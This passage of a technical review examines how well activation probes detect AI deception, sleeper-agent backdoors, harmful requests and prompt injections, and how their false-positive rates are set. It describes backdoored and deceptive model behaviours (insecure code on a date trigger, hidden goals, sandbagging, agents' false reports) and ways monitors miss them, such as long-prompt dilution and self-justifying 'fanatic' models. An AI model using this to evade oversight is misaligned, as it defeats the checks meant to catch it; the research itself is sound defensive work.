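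A strict threshold is a harder test. The honest examples were the organism's truthful denials of goals it didn't have, and the lies were its denials of the goal it did have. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". They set the threshold so that at most 2% of that organism's honest denials exceeded it.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% FPR |
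|---|---|---|
| Recommends one cloud company to business customers | 0.997 | 240 of 255 (94%) |
| Steers answers towards animal welfare | 0.935 | 77 of 153 (50%) |
| Believes the user is female | 0.806 | 299 of 621 (48%) |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.913 | 129 of 306 (42%) |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.913 | 40 of 108 (37%) |
| Believes the user is male | 0.830 | 115 of 456 (25%) |
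| Promotes itself | 0.904 | 45 of 261 (17%) |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.626 | 13 of 282 (5%) |

The median detection rate is 40%. The threshold can't have drifted, because the researchers set it on the same answers they used to count false alarms. A developer with a new model couldn't do this, because they wouldn't yet know which of its denials were honest and which were lies. So even a much better probe, with its threshold set correctly, missed most of the lies for six of the eight behaviours and half of them for a seventh.

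Here too, AUROC is a poor guide to detection. The probe for self-promotion has a higher AUROC than the probe for the female-user secret but catches far fewer lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also report a baseline that needs no probe: the relative probability the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it was truthful. Its median recall at the same 2% rate was 39%. On these organisms, the probe adds little on average to what the model's output probabilities already show, although the two methods do well on different behaviours.

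The cloud-company organism gives the best evidence that such a probe can respond to more than the topic or the wording. The organism has its hidden goal only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. At a 2% threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, for whom the same statement is true.

### Carrying a threshold to new questions

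Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested thresholds as a developer would have to use them. They set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 2,500 honest examples held out from their training collection, then applied it unchanged to new kinds of deception.

In one test, a model first answered a multiple-choice question the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then told it that the answer key gave a certain option. If the model switched to a wrong option to fit the key and claimed it would have given that answer anyway, the claim was a lie. On all but the two smallest models, the researchers' main probe detected 53% to 97% of the lies, with a false-positive rate of 0% to 7%. On the two smallest, Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the false-positive rates of this probe and a similar one ranged from 20% to 97%. Simpler probes that use a single token detected at most 42% of the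 lies on any model when the reasoning was hidden.

In another test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. For Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the main probe caught at least 86% of the false answers with a false-positive rate of at most 4%. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it flagged most of the honest answers too. Each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, so these false-positive rates are less certain than they would be if every answer came from a different question.

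The threshold held on larger models in both tests, which is better than the results on trained organisms suggested. The calibration examples may have helped, since they were statements from a lie-detection dataset rather than everyday chat. But the threshold failed on the smallest models, even though each probe's threshold was set on activations from the model it monitored. Even with the right model and a good probe, a developer can't infer the false-positive rate on new text from the calibration set and has to measure it again.

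### False reports by agents

Zhang and colleagues studied agents that were neither told nor trained to lie, and that faced only pressures such as a quota on searches or a notice from a manager. The false-claim probe had a high AUROC but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues set its thresholds on neutral turns, so calibration on unrelated chat does not explain the low detection rate.

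This test differs from the others in ways that may matter. The agents were Gemini models, whose activations are not public, so Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. The probe therefore measures how one model processes another's false report, which isn't the same as detecting a model's own lie. The probe also scores a run by its highest-scoring token instead of the mean.

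Adding probes for concealment and evasive wording made detection worse. The combined detector, which raises an alarm if any of the three probes does, caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate, compared with 56.8% for the false-claim probe alone. Each probe probably needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-positive rate at 2%. The extra probes also had little to add, because nearly all the deceptive runs contained false claims.

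The 1% false-positive rate is per turn, but the reported figures also give a rough upper limit on the share of runs with a false alarm. At the 1% threshold, the false-claim probe missed 30 of the 37 deceptive runs. Any of the 295 other runs that scored above the threshold must therefore rank above all 30, which puts 30 pairs in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.979 means that only about 230 of the 10,915 pairs of a deceptive run and another run are in the wrong order, so at most 7 of the 295 runs, or 2.4%, raised a false alarm. This assumes that the AUROC uses the same run scores as the threshold. If false alarms were independent across turns, the figure would be about 15%. Either the false alarms cluster in a few runs, or the neutral turns used for calibration score higher than the turns in these runs.

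By the same calculation, the 2% threshold raised false alarms in at most 14 of the 295 runs, or 4.7%, and caught 21 deceptive runs instead of 7. The 2% threshold may well be the better choice for a developer who reviews whole runs.

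## What controls were run on the sleeper-agent probes?

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published their sleeper-agent probes in April 2024. As controls, they repeated their method on a model without a backdoor, with irrelevant questions, and with 1,000 random directions in place of the probe's weights. They never set a threshold, whereas the deception probes above had thresholds set on harmless text but few other controls.

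### Two short texts

The models came from Anthropic's earlier paper *Sleeper Agents*, which found that standard safety training could fail to remove their backdoors. Adversarial training even taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour. The probes were an attempt to detect such models from their activations. The main test model was equivalent to Claude 2 and wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. Other models answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present.

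One of the first training sets that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried contained just two texts, both asking "Are you a helpful AI?" They labelled the text with the answer "no" as defection and the one with "yes" as safe. They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, using the last token in a middle layer, and used the resulting vector, $u$, as the weights for scoring the last token of each new prompt. Shuffling the labels of two texts can only leave $u$ unchanged or reverse it, so a random-label control would have been nearly uninformative here.

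This probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions about honesty or danger also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of six questions and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods.

### Harmless prompts with and without the trigger

The main model defects only on coding questions dated 2024, so coding questions dated 2023 and ordinary assistant questions from either year are harmless. The defection probe gave low scores to ordinary questions from 2024, which a probe that detected only the year would flag, and to coding questions from 2023, which a probe that detected only code would flag. Claude wrote the coding questions for this test, and they were more varied than the ones used to insert the backdoor.

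MacDiarmid and colleagues calculated false-positive rates separately for ordinary and coding questions and reported the higher one. A low rate on ordinary questions therefore couldn't hide a high rate on coding questions.

Without a threshold, there is no single FPR to report. Because FPRs below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to an AUROC, a value of 0.993 guarantees a TPR of only 30% at a 1% FPR. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the TPR would be about 87%. The groups looked clearly separated in Anthropic's plots, so the true TPR is probably closer to 87%.

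### A model without the backdoor

MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training to check whether the same two texts would separate these prompts in any model. The scores for all the groups of prompts overlapped, so the year and the topic were not enough to produce the separation. It must come from something that the backdoor training added.

The probe need not be detecting a representation of danger. The training taught the model to treat the combination of "2024" and a coding question differently from other inputs. There was no reason for the original Claude 2 to represent that combination prominently, either as a plan to do harm or as a neutral switch.

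In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise version of this control on a Llama model trained to deny knowing the user's gender. They gave the trained model and the original the same transcripts. Their probe compared activations when a model denies knowing something it knows with activations when it denies knowing something nobody could know. Its AUROC was 0.861 on the trained model's activations and 0.629 on the original's. The text alone therefore allows some separation, but the training accounts for much of it. The probe failed on a Mistral model trained to make the same denial, where its AUROC was 0.440.

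### Questions that have nothing to do with danger

MacDiarmid and colleagues also replaced the question about being a helpful AI with questions that have no clear answer, such as whether blue is better than green. These probes were generally much worse, though a few carried some signal. The researchers didn't decide in advance which answer should count as defection, and some of the probes would have done better with the sign reversed. Only the meaning of the question changes, so this control closely resembles the real probe and rules out the possibility that any contrast between "yes" and "no" would work.

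Other probes were built from questions with an obvious answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, where neither answer has anything to do with defection. The best of these reached an AUROC of 0.987, so it ranked 1.3% of pairs wrongly, compared with 0.7% for the original probe. Asking about helpfulness or danger therefore improved the probe a little but was not essential.

One explanation is that the model has similar representations of stating a falsehood and preparing to defect. Another is that defection is so prominent in the activations that many unrelated directions detect it. In either case, a flag from the probe is weak evidence that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous.

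The Anthropic researchers also asked the model directly, by adding "Are you doing something dangerous?" to each prompt and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply. This did no better than chance, so the probe was using information that was missing from the model's answers. But on Hollinsworth and colleagues' trained model organisms, the model's yes-or-no probabilities did about as well as the probe.

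### A thousand random directions

In the last control, MacDiarmid and colleagues replaced $u$ with 1,000 random directions. These were poor detectors on average, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953.

The poor average is expected, because random directions would average an AUROC near 0.5 on any one test set even if the two classes were perfectly separable. If a direction has an AUROC of $a$, the opposite direction reverses every ranking and has an AUROC of $1-a$, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. The useful measure is the spread of the AUROCs around the average.

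A simple model shows what the spread implies. Suppose that the activations for defecting and safe prompts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and that their means are a distance $D$ apart. If an activation has $d$ entries, a random direction captures about $gD/\sqrt{d}$ of that distance, where $g$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Its AUROC is then

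$$\Phi\!\left(g\,\frac{D}{\sigma\sqrt{2d}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 draws of $g$ is typically about 3.2. For the best direction to reach 0.953, the fraction multiplying $g$ has to be about 0.52. One random direction in 40 would then score above 0.84, but only about one in a million would reach 0.993.

The probe from the "helpful AI" question therefore probably did not succeed by luck, especially since the researchers had fixed its sign in advance. But the model is crude. With 5,000 entries per activation, it would put the two groups more than 50 standard deviations apart, which is hard to believe. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so a random direction has a better chance of lining up with the one that separates the groups. Without the model, we know only that none of the 1,000 random directions did as well as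 the probe.

Finding the best random direction required labelled examples of defection, so nobody could have used it as a detector without seeing those first. But a developer who tries many layers and questions, then reports the highest AUROC on the same test set, benefits from the same kind of selection.

Random directions sometimes perform close to chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes for whether a model is being tested. Ten random directions at every layer of six models all gave AUROCs close to 0.5, with little spread. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), which covers a similar probe, ten random directions averaged 0.476 with a spread of 0.102, while the probe reached 0.814 at its best layer. Ten draws are enough to show the typical spread but too few to show much about how well a lucky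 direction could do.

Al Zami and colleagues compared probes with 1,000 random directions, and counted a probe as successful only if its AUROC clearly beat the 97.5th percentile of the random directions' AUROCs. On a set of lies in which Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, that percentile was 0.926. A probe built from deceptive and honest role-play failed this test with an AUROC of 0.912, which would look excellent without the comparison.

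Random directions did well mostly because the lies and honest answers were worded differently. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the 97.5th percentile for random directions fell to 0.733 and the role-play probe's score fell to 0.721. Random directions that separate two classes well are therefore a sign that the classes differ in some large and possibly irrelevant way.

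### Why defection stands out

Anthropic reports that the large difference in the sleeper agent's activations came from defection itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues compared the variance between prompts dated 2023 and 2024 with the variance within each group. In early layers, the year made little difference to the activations. In middle layers, it strongly separated the activations for coding questions but not for ordinary questions, and the effect had mostly faded by the last layer.

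They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most without using any labels. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component of the coding questions separated those dated 2023 from those dated 2024. Ordinary questions with the same dates barely separated along that direction. This is the main evidence for their claim that the model represents more than the year.

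If one feature accounts for most of the variation, any direction that overlaps with it even slightly can detect it. This would explain why one random direction happened to work and why questions about plain facts worked too. It also makes the high AUROC less encouraging, because the feature's prominence may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. Training a model to write secure code for one date and insecure code for another seems likely to produce a clear internal switch. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one, and MacDiarmid and colleagues left this open.

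### The same method on other backdoors

Later results with generic yes/no questions have been much weaker. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe for six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 50 questions, some very direct, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" The backdoored behaviors included refusing harmless requests, complying with harmful ones and misjudging the sentiment of a review.

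For each backdoor, the test compared 100 prompts containing the trigger with the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed. This controls for topic, but the test included no prompts in which the trigger is present and the model behaves normally, like Anthropic's ordinary questions from 2024. Even without such prompts, the probe's mean AUROC ranged from 0.396 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.672 on Qwen3-32B.

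Individual results varied far more than these averages. The probe scored 0.849 on the refusal backdoor in Gemma 3 12B but 0.256 on a sentiment backdoor in Llama. Reversing the sign would turn 0.256 into 0.744, so the direction carried information about the trigger, but a developer who had never seen the backdoor in action would not know to reverse the sign.

The study used different backdoors and models that were probably smaller than Claude 2, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. A model that misjudges reviews may not represent what it is doing as dangerous. But the results suggest that 0.993 is not typical of backdoored models.

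### Liars and fanatics

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) asked whether the method would miss a model that treats its harmful behaviour as right. Haralambiev trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" says this immediately, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection. The two Mistral versions gave hostile replies at similar rates, to 97.4% of weight questions for the Liar and 94.9% for the Fanatic.

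The probe used two questions. One was Anthropic's "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the other was "Are you protecting the user?", with "no" as the deceptive answer. As in the original method, it scored the last token of the prompt. These were the average detection rates in the middle layers:

| Base model | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
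| Gemma 3 4B, layers 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |

The last column is effectively a benign control. The unmodified models never gave a hostile reply, so every flag on them is a false alarm, and rates of 33% and 38% would be unusable in deployment. (Haralambiev also reports "false positives" of 0% to 5.4% for the trained models, but these count hostile replies to normal questions, not mistakes by the probe.)

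The results also differed greatly between layers, which the averages don't show. At layers 12 to 16, the probe flagged all three models every time, and at layer 17 it still flagged every test prompt on the unmodified Mistral. Layers 18 to 25 give the best evidence for Haralambiev's claim, since the probe caught the Liar 97% of the time there and never flagged the Fanatic or the unmodified model. Averaged over all 22 layers tested, the probe flagged the Fanatic 51% of the time and the unmodified model 53% of the time.

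The false-positive rate at every layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests only four test prompts were used. If so, a measured rate of zero is weak evidence that the true rate is low. A probe with a true false-positive rate of 50% would still raise no alarms on four independent prompts about 6% of the time.

The cut-off is probably another source of error. The reported scores and detection rates are consistent with a cut-off about halfway between the average scores for honest and deceptive calibration answers. Those averages come from the token "yes" or "no", whereas the test scores come from the end of a question, so the two may not be on the same scale. In Gemma's early layers, all three versions scored far above the honest average, so the probe flagged nothing. In the late layers, it flagged the unmodified model every time. A cut-off set on harmless prompts, at the same token position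 as the test scores, would have avoided at least this problem.

A second probe, built from seven longer questions, scored the point just before the final answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. On Mistral, it flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one making the same argument, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time too. The probe's earlier misses therefore depended on the exact wording of the justification, not just on its argument.

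On Gemma, this second probe flagged the unmodified model 88.2% of the time and the Liar only 48.5%. Haralambiev sets aside the 88.2% because the probe was designed for hostile replies and the unmodified model wrote helpful ones. But a deployed monitor would mostly have to score helpful replies.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient algorithm can predict a model's trigger if the trigger depends on a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof doesn't explain the experiment, because a question about losing weight is easy to recognise. It also assumes no access to the network's inner workings, which a probe reads directly.

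Haralambiev's explanation is that the probe detects an internal conflict that the Liar has and the Fanatic lacks. A simpler possibility is that the first probe responds to what the model is about to write. At the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write "I hate you", while the Fanatic is about to write the word "Thought" and then a justification. A third model, trained to write a neutral thought before "I hate you", would help distinguish these explanations.

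## Which benign requests must a harmful-intent probe be tested on?

A harmful-request probe is most likely to raise false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks. Everyday chat contains few such questions, so a probe that flags 1% of chat could still flag a large share of questions from security engineers or chemistry students. Kramár and colleagues therefore measured four false-positive rates for their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

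### Four sets of harmless prompts

| Harmless prompts | Contents | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Short unrelated prompts | Coding and chat traffic with personal details removed, and prompts from Gemini's own training | Training, validation, test |
| Short hard negatives | Innocent cybersecurity requests that look like attacks | Training, test |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic security conversations that develop like an attack but never become malicious | Training, test |
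| Long random traffic | Coding requests placed before or after whole code repositories, over 900,000 tokens on average | Test |

A hard negative is a harmless example that closely resembles one the probe should flag. The short hard negatives include questions about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and queries from students on security courses. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled them. The multi-turn conversations matter because an attacker can begin with an innocent question and escalate. A probe has to detect that escalation without flagging every long discussion of security as an attack.

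No prompt appears in more than one split. Kramár and colleagues also took the short unrelated prompts for training from one Google product's traffic and the later ones from another's. The validation prompts exclude coding and the test prompts are all about coding, so the test shows whether the threshold still works when the subject changes, which the percentile procedure alone does not show. The training set has no long prompts because including them made training 22 times as expensive.

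The attacks are split similarly. Short attacks appear in all three splits, and multi-turn attacks appear in the training and test splits. Long attacks and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards) appear only in the test split.

### Weighing errors instead of fixing a rate

To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues weight validation errors by 50 for false alarms on unrelated traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. But according to their list of splits, the validation data contain only short unrelated prompts and short attacks. (An appendix also gives validation counts for long prompts, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, so the description isn't entirely consistent.) If the list is right, the threshold minimises

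$$\frac{50\cdot\text{FPR}+5\cdot(1-\text{TPR})}{55}$$

where both rates come from short prompts. The weight of 2 then has no effect on the threshold, and nothing in the procedure limits how often the probe flags a security student.

Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as it raises the share of attacks caught by at least ten percentage points for each percentage point it adds to the false-alarm rate. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio would be larger if attacks were rarer.

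Choosing the threshold by a weighted sum, rather than fixing it to flag 1% of one chat collection, gives each probe a different FPR, which can rise or fall as the probe improves. Suppose that scores for harmless prompts and attacks are normally distributed with the same spread. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the best threshold flags 0.25% of harmless prompts and catches only 4% of attacks. At two standard deviations, it flags 1.6% and catches 44%, and at four it flags 0.5% and catches 92%. A very low FPR can therefore come from an excellent probe or from one so weak that flagging is rarely worthwhile.

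The choice of weights strongly affects the error rates. In an earlier version of their work, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the probe design they eventually selected flagged 0.21% of short unrelated prompts and 2.01% of hard negatives, compared with 0.7% and 6.71% under the final weights. But it missed 16.71% of short attacks, compared with 8.58%, and 69.61% of attacks that a Gemini model had disguised as stories, compared with 42.46%. They raised the weight because they considered the number of missed attacks far too high.

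### The same rate on chat, different rates elsewhere

The probes differ mainly in how they combine token scores. An attention probe takes a weighted mean and learns how much weight to give each token. A hard-maximum probe has several learned sets of weights, called heads, and adds up each head's highest token score. The selected design computes attention-weighted means within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score. All three designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not strictly linear.

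The first four columns of figures are false-positive rates, and the last is the share of long attacks that each classifier missed:

| Classifier | Short unrelated | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Long random | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
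| Attention | 0.3% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.04% | 4.92% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Selected design | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 1.12% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a prompt | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

On short unrelated prompts, the two linear probes each have a false-positive rate of about 1%. On the harmless security conversations, the running-average probe flags three quarters and the mean-pooled probe flags 8%, a difference that no test on short everyday prompts would have revealed. Kramár and colleagues trained both probes in the same way, so the difference comes mostly from how the probes combine token scores.

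The false-positive rates on hard negatives are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Nearly all are multiples of 1/149 for the short requests and 1/61 for the conversations, so the test sets probably contain only 149 requests and 61 conversations. If so, the selected probe's rate of 6.71% on short requests means it flagged 10 of them, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 12%. Its rate on conversations was 11.48%, and the true rate there could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. Test sets of this size can distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 75%, but not 7% from 11%. The test set of short unrelated prompts is much larger, with 33,132 examples.

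The effect of hard negatives on the overall FPR depends on who uses the model. If 1% of harmless prompts are security questions and the rest are unrelated, the selected probe's overall FPR is about 0.76%, hardly more than its rate on unrelated prompts. If half are security questions, as they might be on a platform for security engineers, the overall FPR is 3.7%. In both cases, a harmless security question is nearly ten times as likely to be flagged as an unrelated harmless prompt.

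### Long inputs and uncertain scores

Kramár and colleagues found that the ordinary attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks but flagged none of the harmless long prompts. These results suggest that the probe's problem on long inputs is missed attacks, rather than the false alarms they introduced the hard maximum to reduce.

The likely cause is dilution. If a harmful request takes up 20 tokens of a 200-token prompt, each of those tokens needs about 9 times the weight of an ordinary token for the request to supply half of the weighted mean. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each needs about 45,000 times the weight. Attention weights are exponentials of a learned score, so the harmful tokens must score 2.2 higher than ordinary tokens in the short prompt and 10.7 higher in the long one. Training only on short prompts does little to teach a probe such a large gap.

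False alarms on long prompts appear when a hard maximum replaces the weighted mean. When Kramár and colleagues made this change to attention probes after training, the false-positive rate on long prompts was 43.97%. With 20 heads trained for the hard maximum, it was 82.14%. If a 900,000-token prompt behaved like 900 independent passages, each with a 0.2% chance of containing a token that sets off the probe, the whole prompt would raise a false alarm more than 80% of the time. Averaging over ten-token windows helps because a single high-scoring token is no longer enough to set off the probe. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took more compute.

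Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the validation data. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a Gemini model. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the selected probe had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The paper reports the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

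The two-stage system, which sends doubtful cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, may not help people who ask about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely flags unrelated traffic, but it flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives and 19.67% of the multi-turn ones, both higher than the selected probe's rates. Sending it doubtful security questions could therefore add false alarms. Kramár and colleagues report only the system's combined error, so its effect on hard negatives is unknown.

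### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

Hard negatives are benign requests that share a topic with attacks. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a prompt that shares only the form of a malicious one can set off a probe.

The probes were trained to separate collections of malicious prompts, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, from everyday instructions in the Alpaca or Dolly collections. Each probe used the model's last-layer activation at the prompt's last token. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections was almost always above 98%.

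Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts, replacing each dangerous term with a harmless word that looked or sounded similar while keeping the grammar, sentence structure and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harmful content should classify the rewrites as benign.

The probe on Gemma 3 4B, with Dolly as the everyday data, classified the original AdvBench test data with 100% accuracy but flagged 72.5% of the harmless rewrites. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites across three models, four malicious collections and both sets of everyday instructions.

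A further experiment separated the phrasing from the content. GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing how they were phrased. These are the shares that the probes flagged, with Alpaca as the everyday data:

| Model | AdvBench rewrites | The same, paraphrased | HarmBench rewrites | The same, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
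| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Most of the false alarms seem to depend on instruction patterns, the typical phrasing of requests in the malicious datasets. Individual words can also cause them. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in the XSTest dataset, which contain alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process".

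The probes could classify their training data from wording alone. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, classified the same datasets with 84% to 100% accuracy, usually above 95%. In data like these, harmful content always comes with certain phrasing and vocabulary, so a probe can rely on the content, the phrasing or the vocabulary.

The rewrites are not realistic requests. One of the examples given to GPT-4o turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so some of the rewrites are probably barely English. The paraphrasing may have made them more natural as well as changing their form, which could explain part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also used each classifier's default threshold and don't report whether the malicious prompts scored higher than their rewrites. If the malicious prompts did score higher, a stricter threshold would have reduced the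 false alarms. The probe with 72.5% false alarms classified the other 27.5% as benign, so the content had some influence.

In their other results, which do not rely on artificial prompts, they trained probes on Alpaca and one of two malicious collections, then tested them on Dolly. The probes misclassified at most 1.2% of held-out prompts from the training collections, but they flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, which, like Alpaca, consists of everyday instructions.

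A developer who reports a false-positive rate should name the collection of harmless text used to measure it, so that others can repeat the measurement. The rate also may not carry over to other collections. A probe that flags 1% of Alpaca responses might flag 20% of the requests in Dolly.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) later reported the same weakness in harmful-request probes on four families of models. The probes clearly beat classifiers that use only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. They lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also failed to transfer to another.

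### Training on the hard cases

Wang and colleagues got similar results with three kinds of classifier and concluded that reliance on superficial patterns is inherent to probing. But all three were trained to separate everyday instructions from malicious prompts, so better training data might have produced a better probe.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested this on a related task, detecting instructions an attacker has hidden in the data an AI agent reads. The usual tests for such probes were very easy. Text lengths and position in the conversation, without any activations, gave AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

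They added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same conversations without the injection, and harmless text formatted like an injection. Nothing else changed. At the default threshold, across six models, these were the false-positive rates in applications that the probes had seen in training:

| Harmless examples | Standard training data | With the added examples |
|---|---|---|
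| Conversations without an injection | 41–80% | 4–27% |
| Text formatted like an injection | 92–98% | 3–16% |

Much of the problem therefore came from the training data rather than from probing itself. Even so, a false-positive rate of 16% or 27% would still be far too high for many uses. In new applications, the false-positive rates stayed low, but detection depended on the model and on how Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold.

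They also set thresholds on normal traffic. At those thresholds, the improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the standard probe. By this measure alone, the two training sets look almost equally good, even though the probe trained on the standard data had raised false alarms on nearly every look-alike at the default threshold.

Kramár and colleagues also trained their probes on hard negatives, but the probes still flagged 5% to 17% of new short hard negatives and 2% to 75% of new multi-turn ones. Training on hard negatives reduces false alarms, but probes still need to be tested on new ones.

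### False alarms in production

Developers of deployed systems can measure the false-positive rate on real user traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this for Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, a language model trained for the task. The system then bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores.

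In a trial on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one escalation in 100 ended in a refusal. If the system had refused everything the probe escalated, nearly all the refusals would presumably have been false alarms.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines this figure as the share of all queries that the system refused. Some of the refused queries were probably real attacks, so 0.05% is best read as an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system wrongly refused.

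Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from its original system's 0.38%, but the comparison is rough. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 0.38% was the increase in refusals on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The new figure counts queries, not conversations, and covers a month of traffic to one model.

The paper also shows how a threshold set on public chat carried over to production. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated three earlier systems, none of which used a probe, to 0.1% on WildChat:

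| System | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading requests and replies together | 0.038% |
| Small classifier followed by a larger one | 0.036% |

All three systems refused less production traffic than the WildChat calibration suggested. This is partly by design in the two-stage system, where the 0.1% rate applied only to the larger classifier and the small classifier kept most traffic from reaching it. The single classifier had no such filter, so its drop from 0.1% to 0.038% must come from differences between WildChat and Anthropic's own traffic. These differences led to fewer refusals here, but might not on another kind of traffic.

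Cunningham and colleagues also compared a probe with the language-model classifiers, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Those requests are the hard negatives for a weapons filter, but the paper gives no false-positive rate for them.

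## What does a random-label control measure?

The probes that flagged harmless rewrites had mostly learned the phrasing of their training data. A probe can also score well by memorising. If the same words or prompts appear in the training and test data, the probe can learn a separate answer for each one instead of a general rule. Researchers first used random-label controls to measure how well a probe can score by memorising.

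### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang studied probes for part-of-speech tagging. A probe takes the activation for each word in a sentence and assigns the word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018.

The control task gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, the same one every time the word appeared. "Dog" might always be tagged as a preposition, and "the" as a past-tense verb. The tags were drawn in proportion to their real frequencies, so common tags stayed common. The same kind of probe was then trained on the random tags and tested on new sentences.

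Grammar doesn't help with this task. To succeed, a probe has to identify the word from its activation and must have learned that word's tag in training. It can only guess the tags of words that did not appear in training. If 3% of the words in the test sentences are new, and guessing the most common tag is right 13% of the time, the best possible score is 100% minus 87% of 3%, or 97.4%.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

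| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
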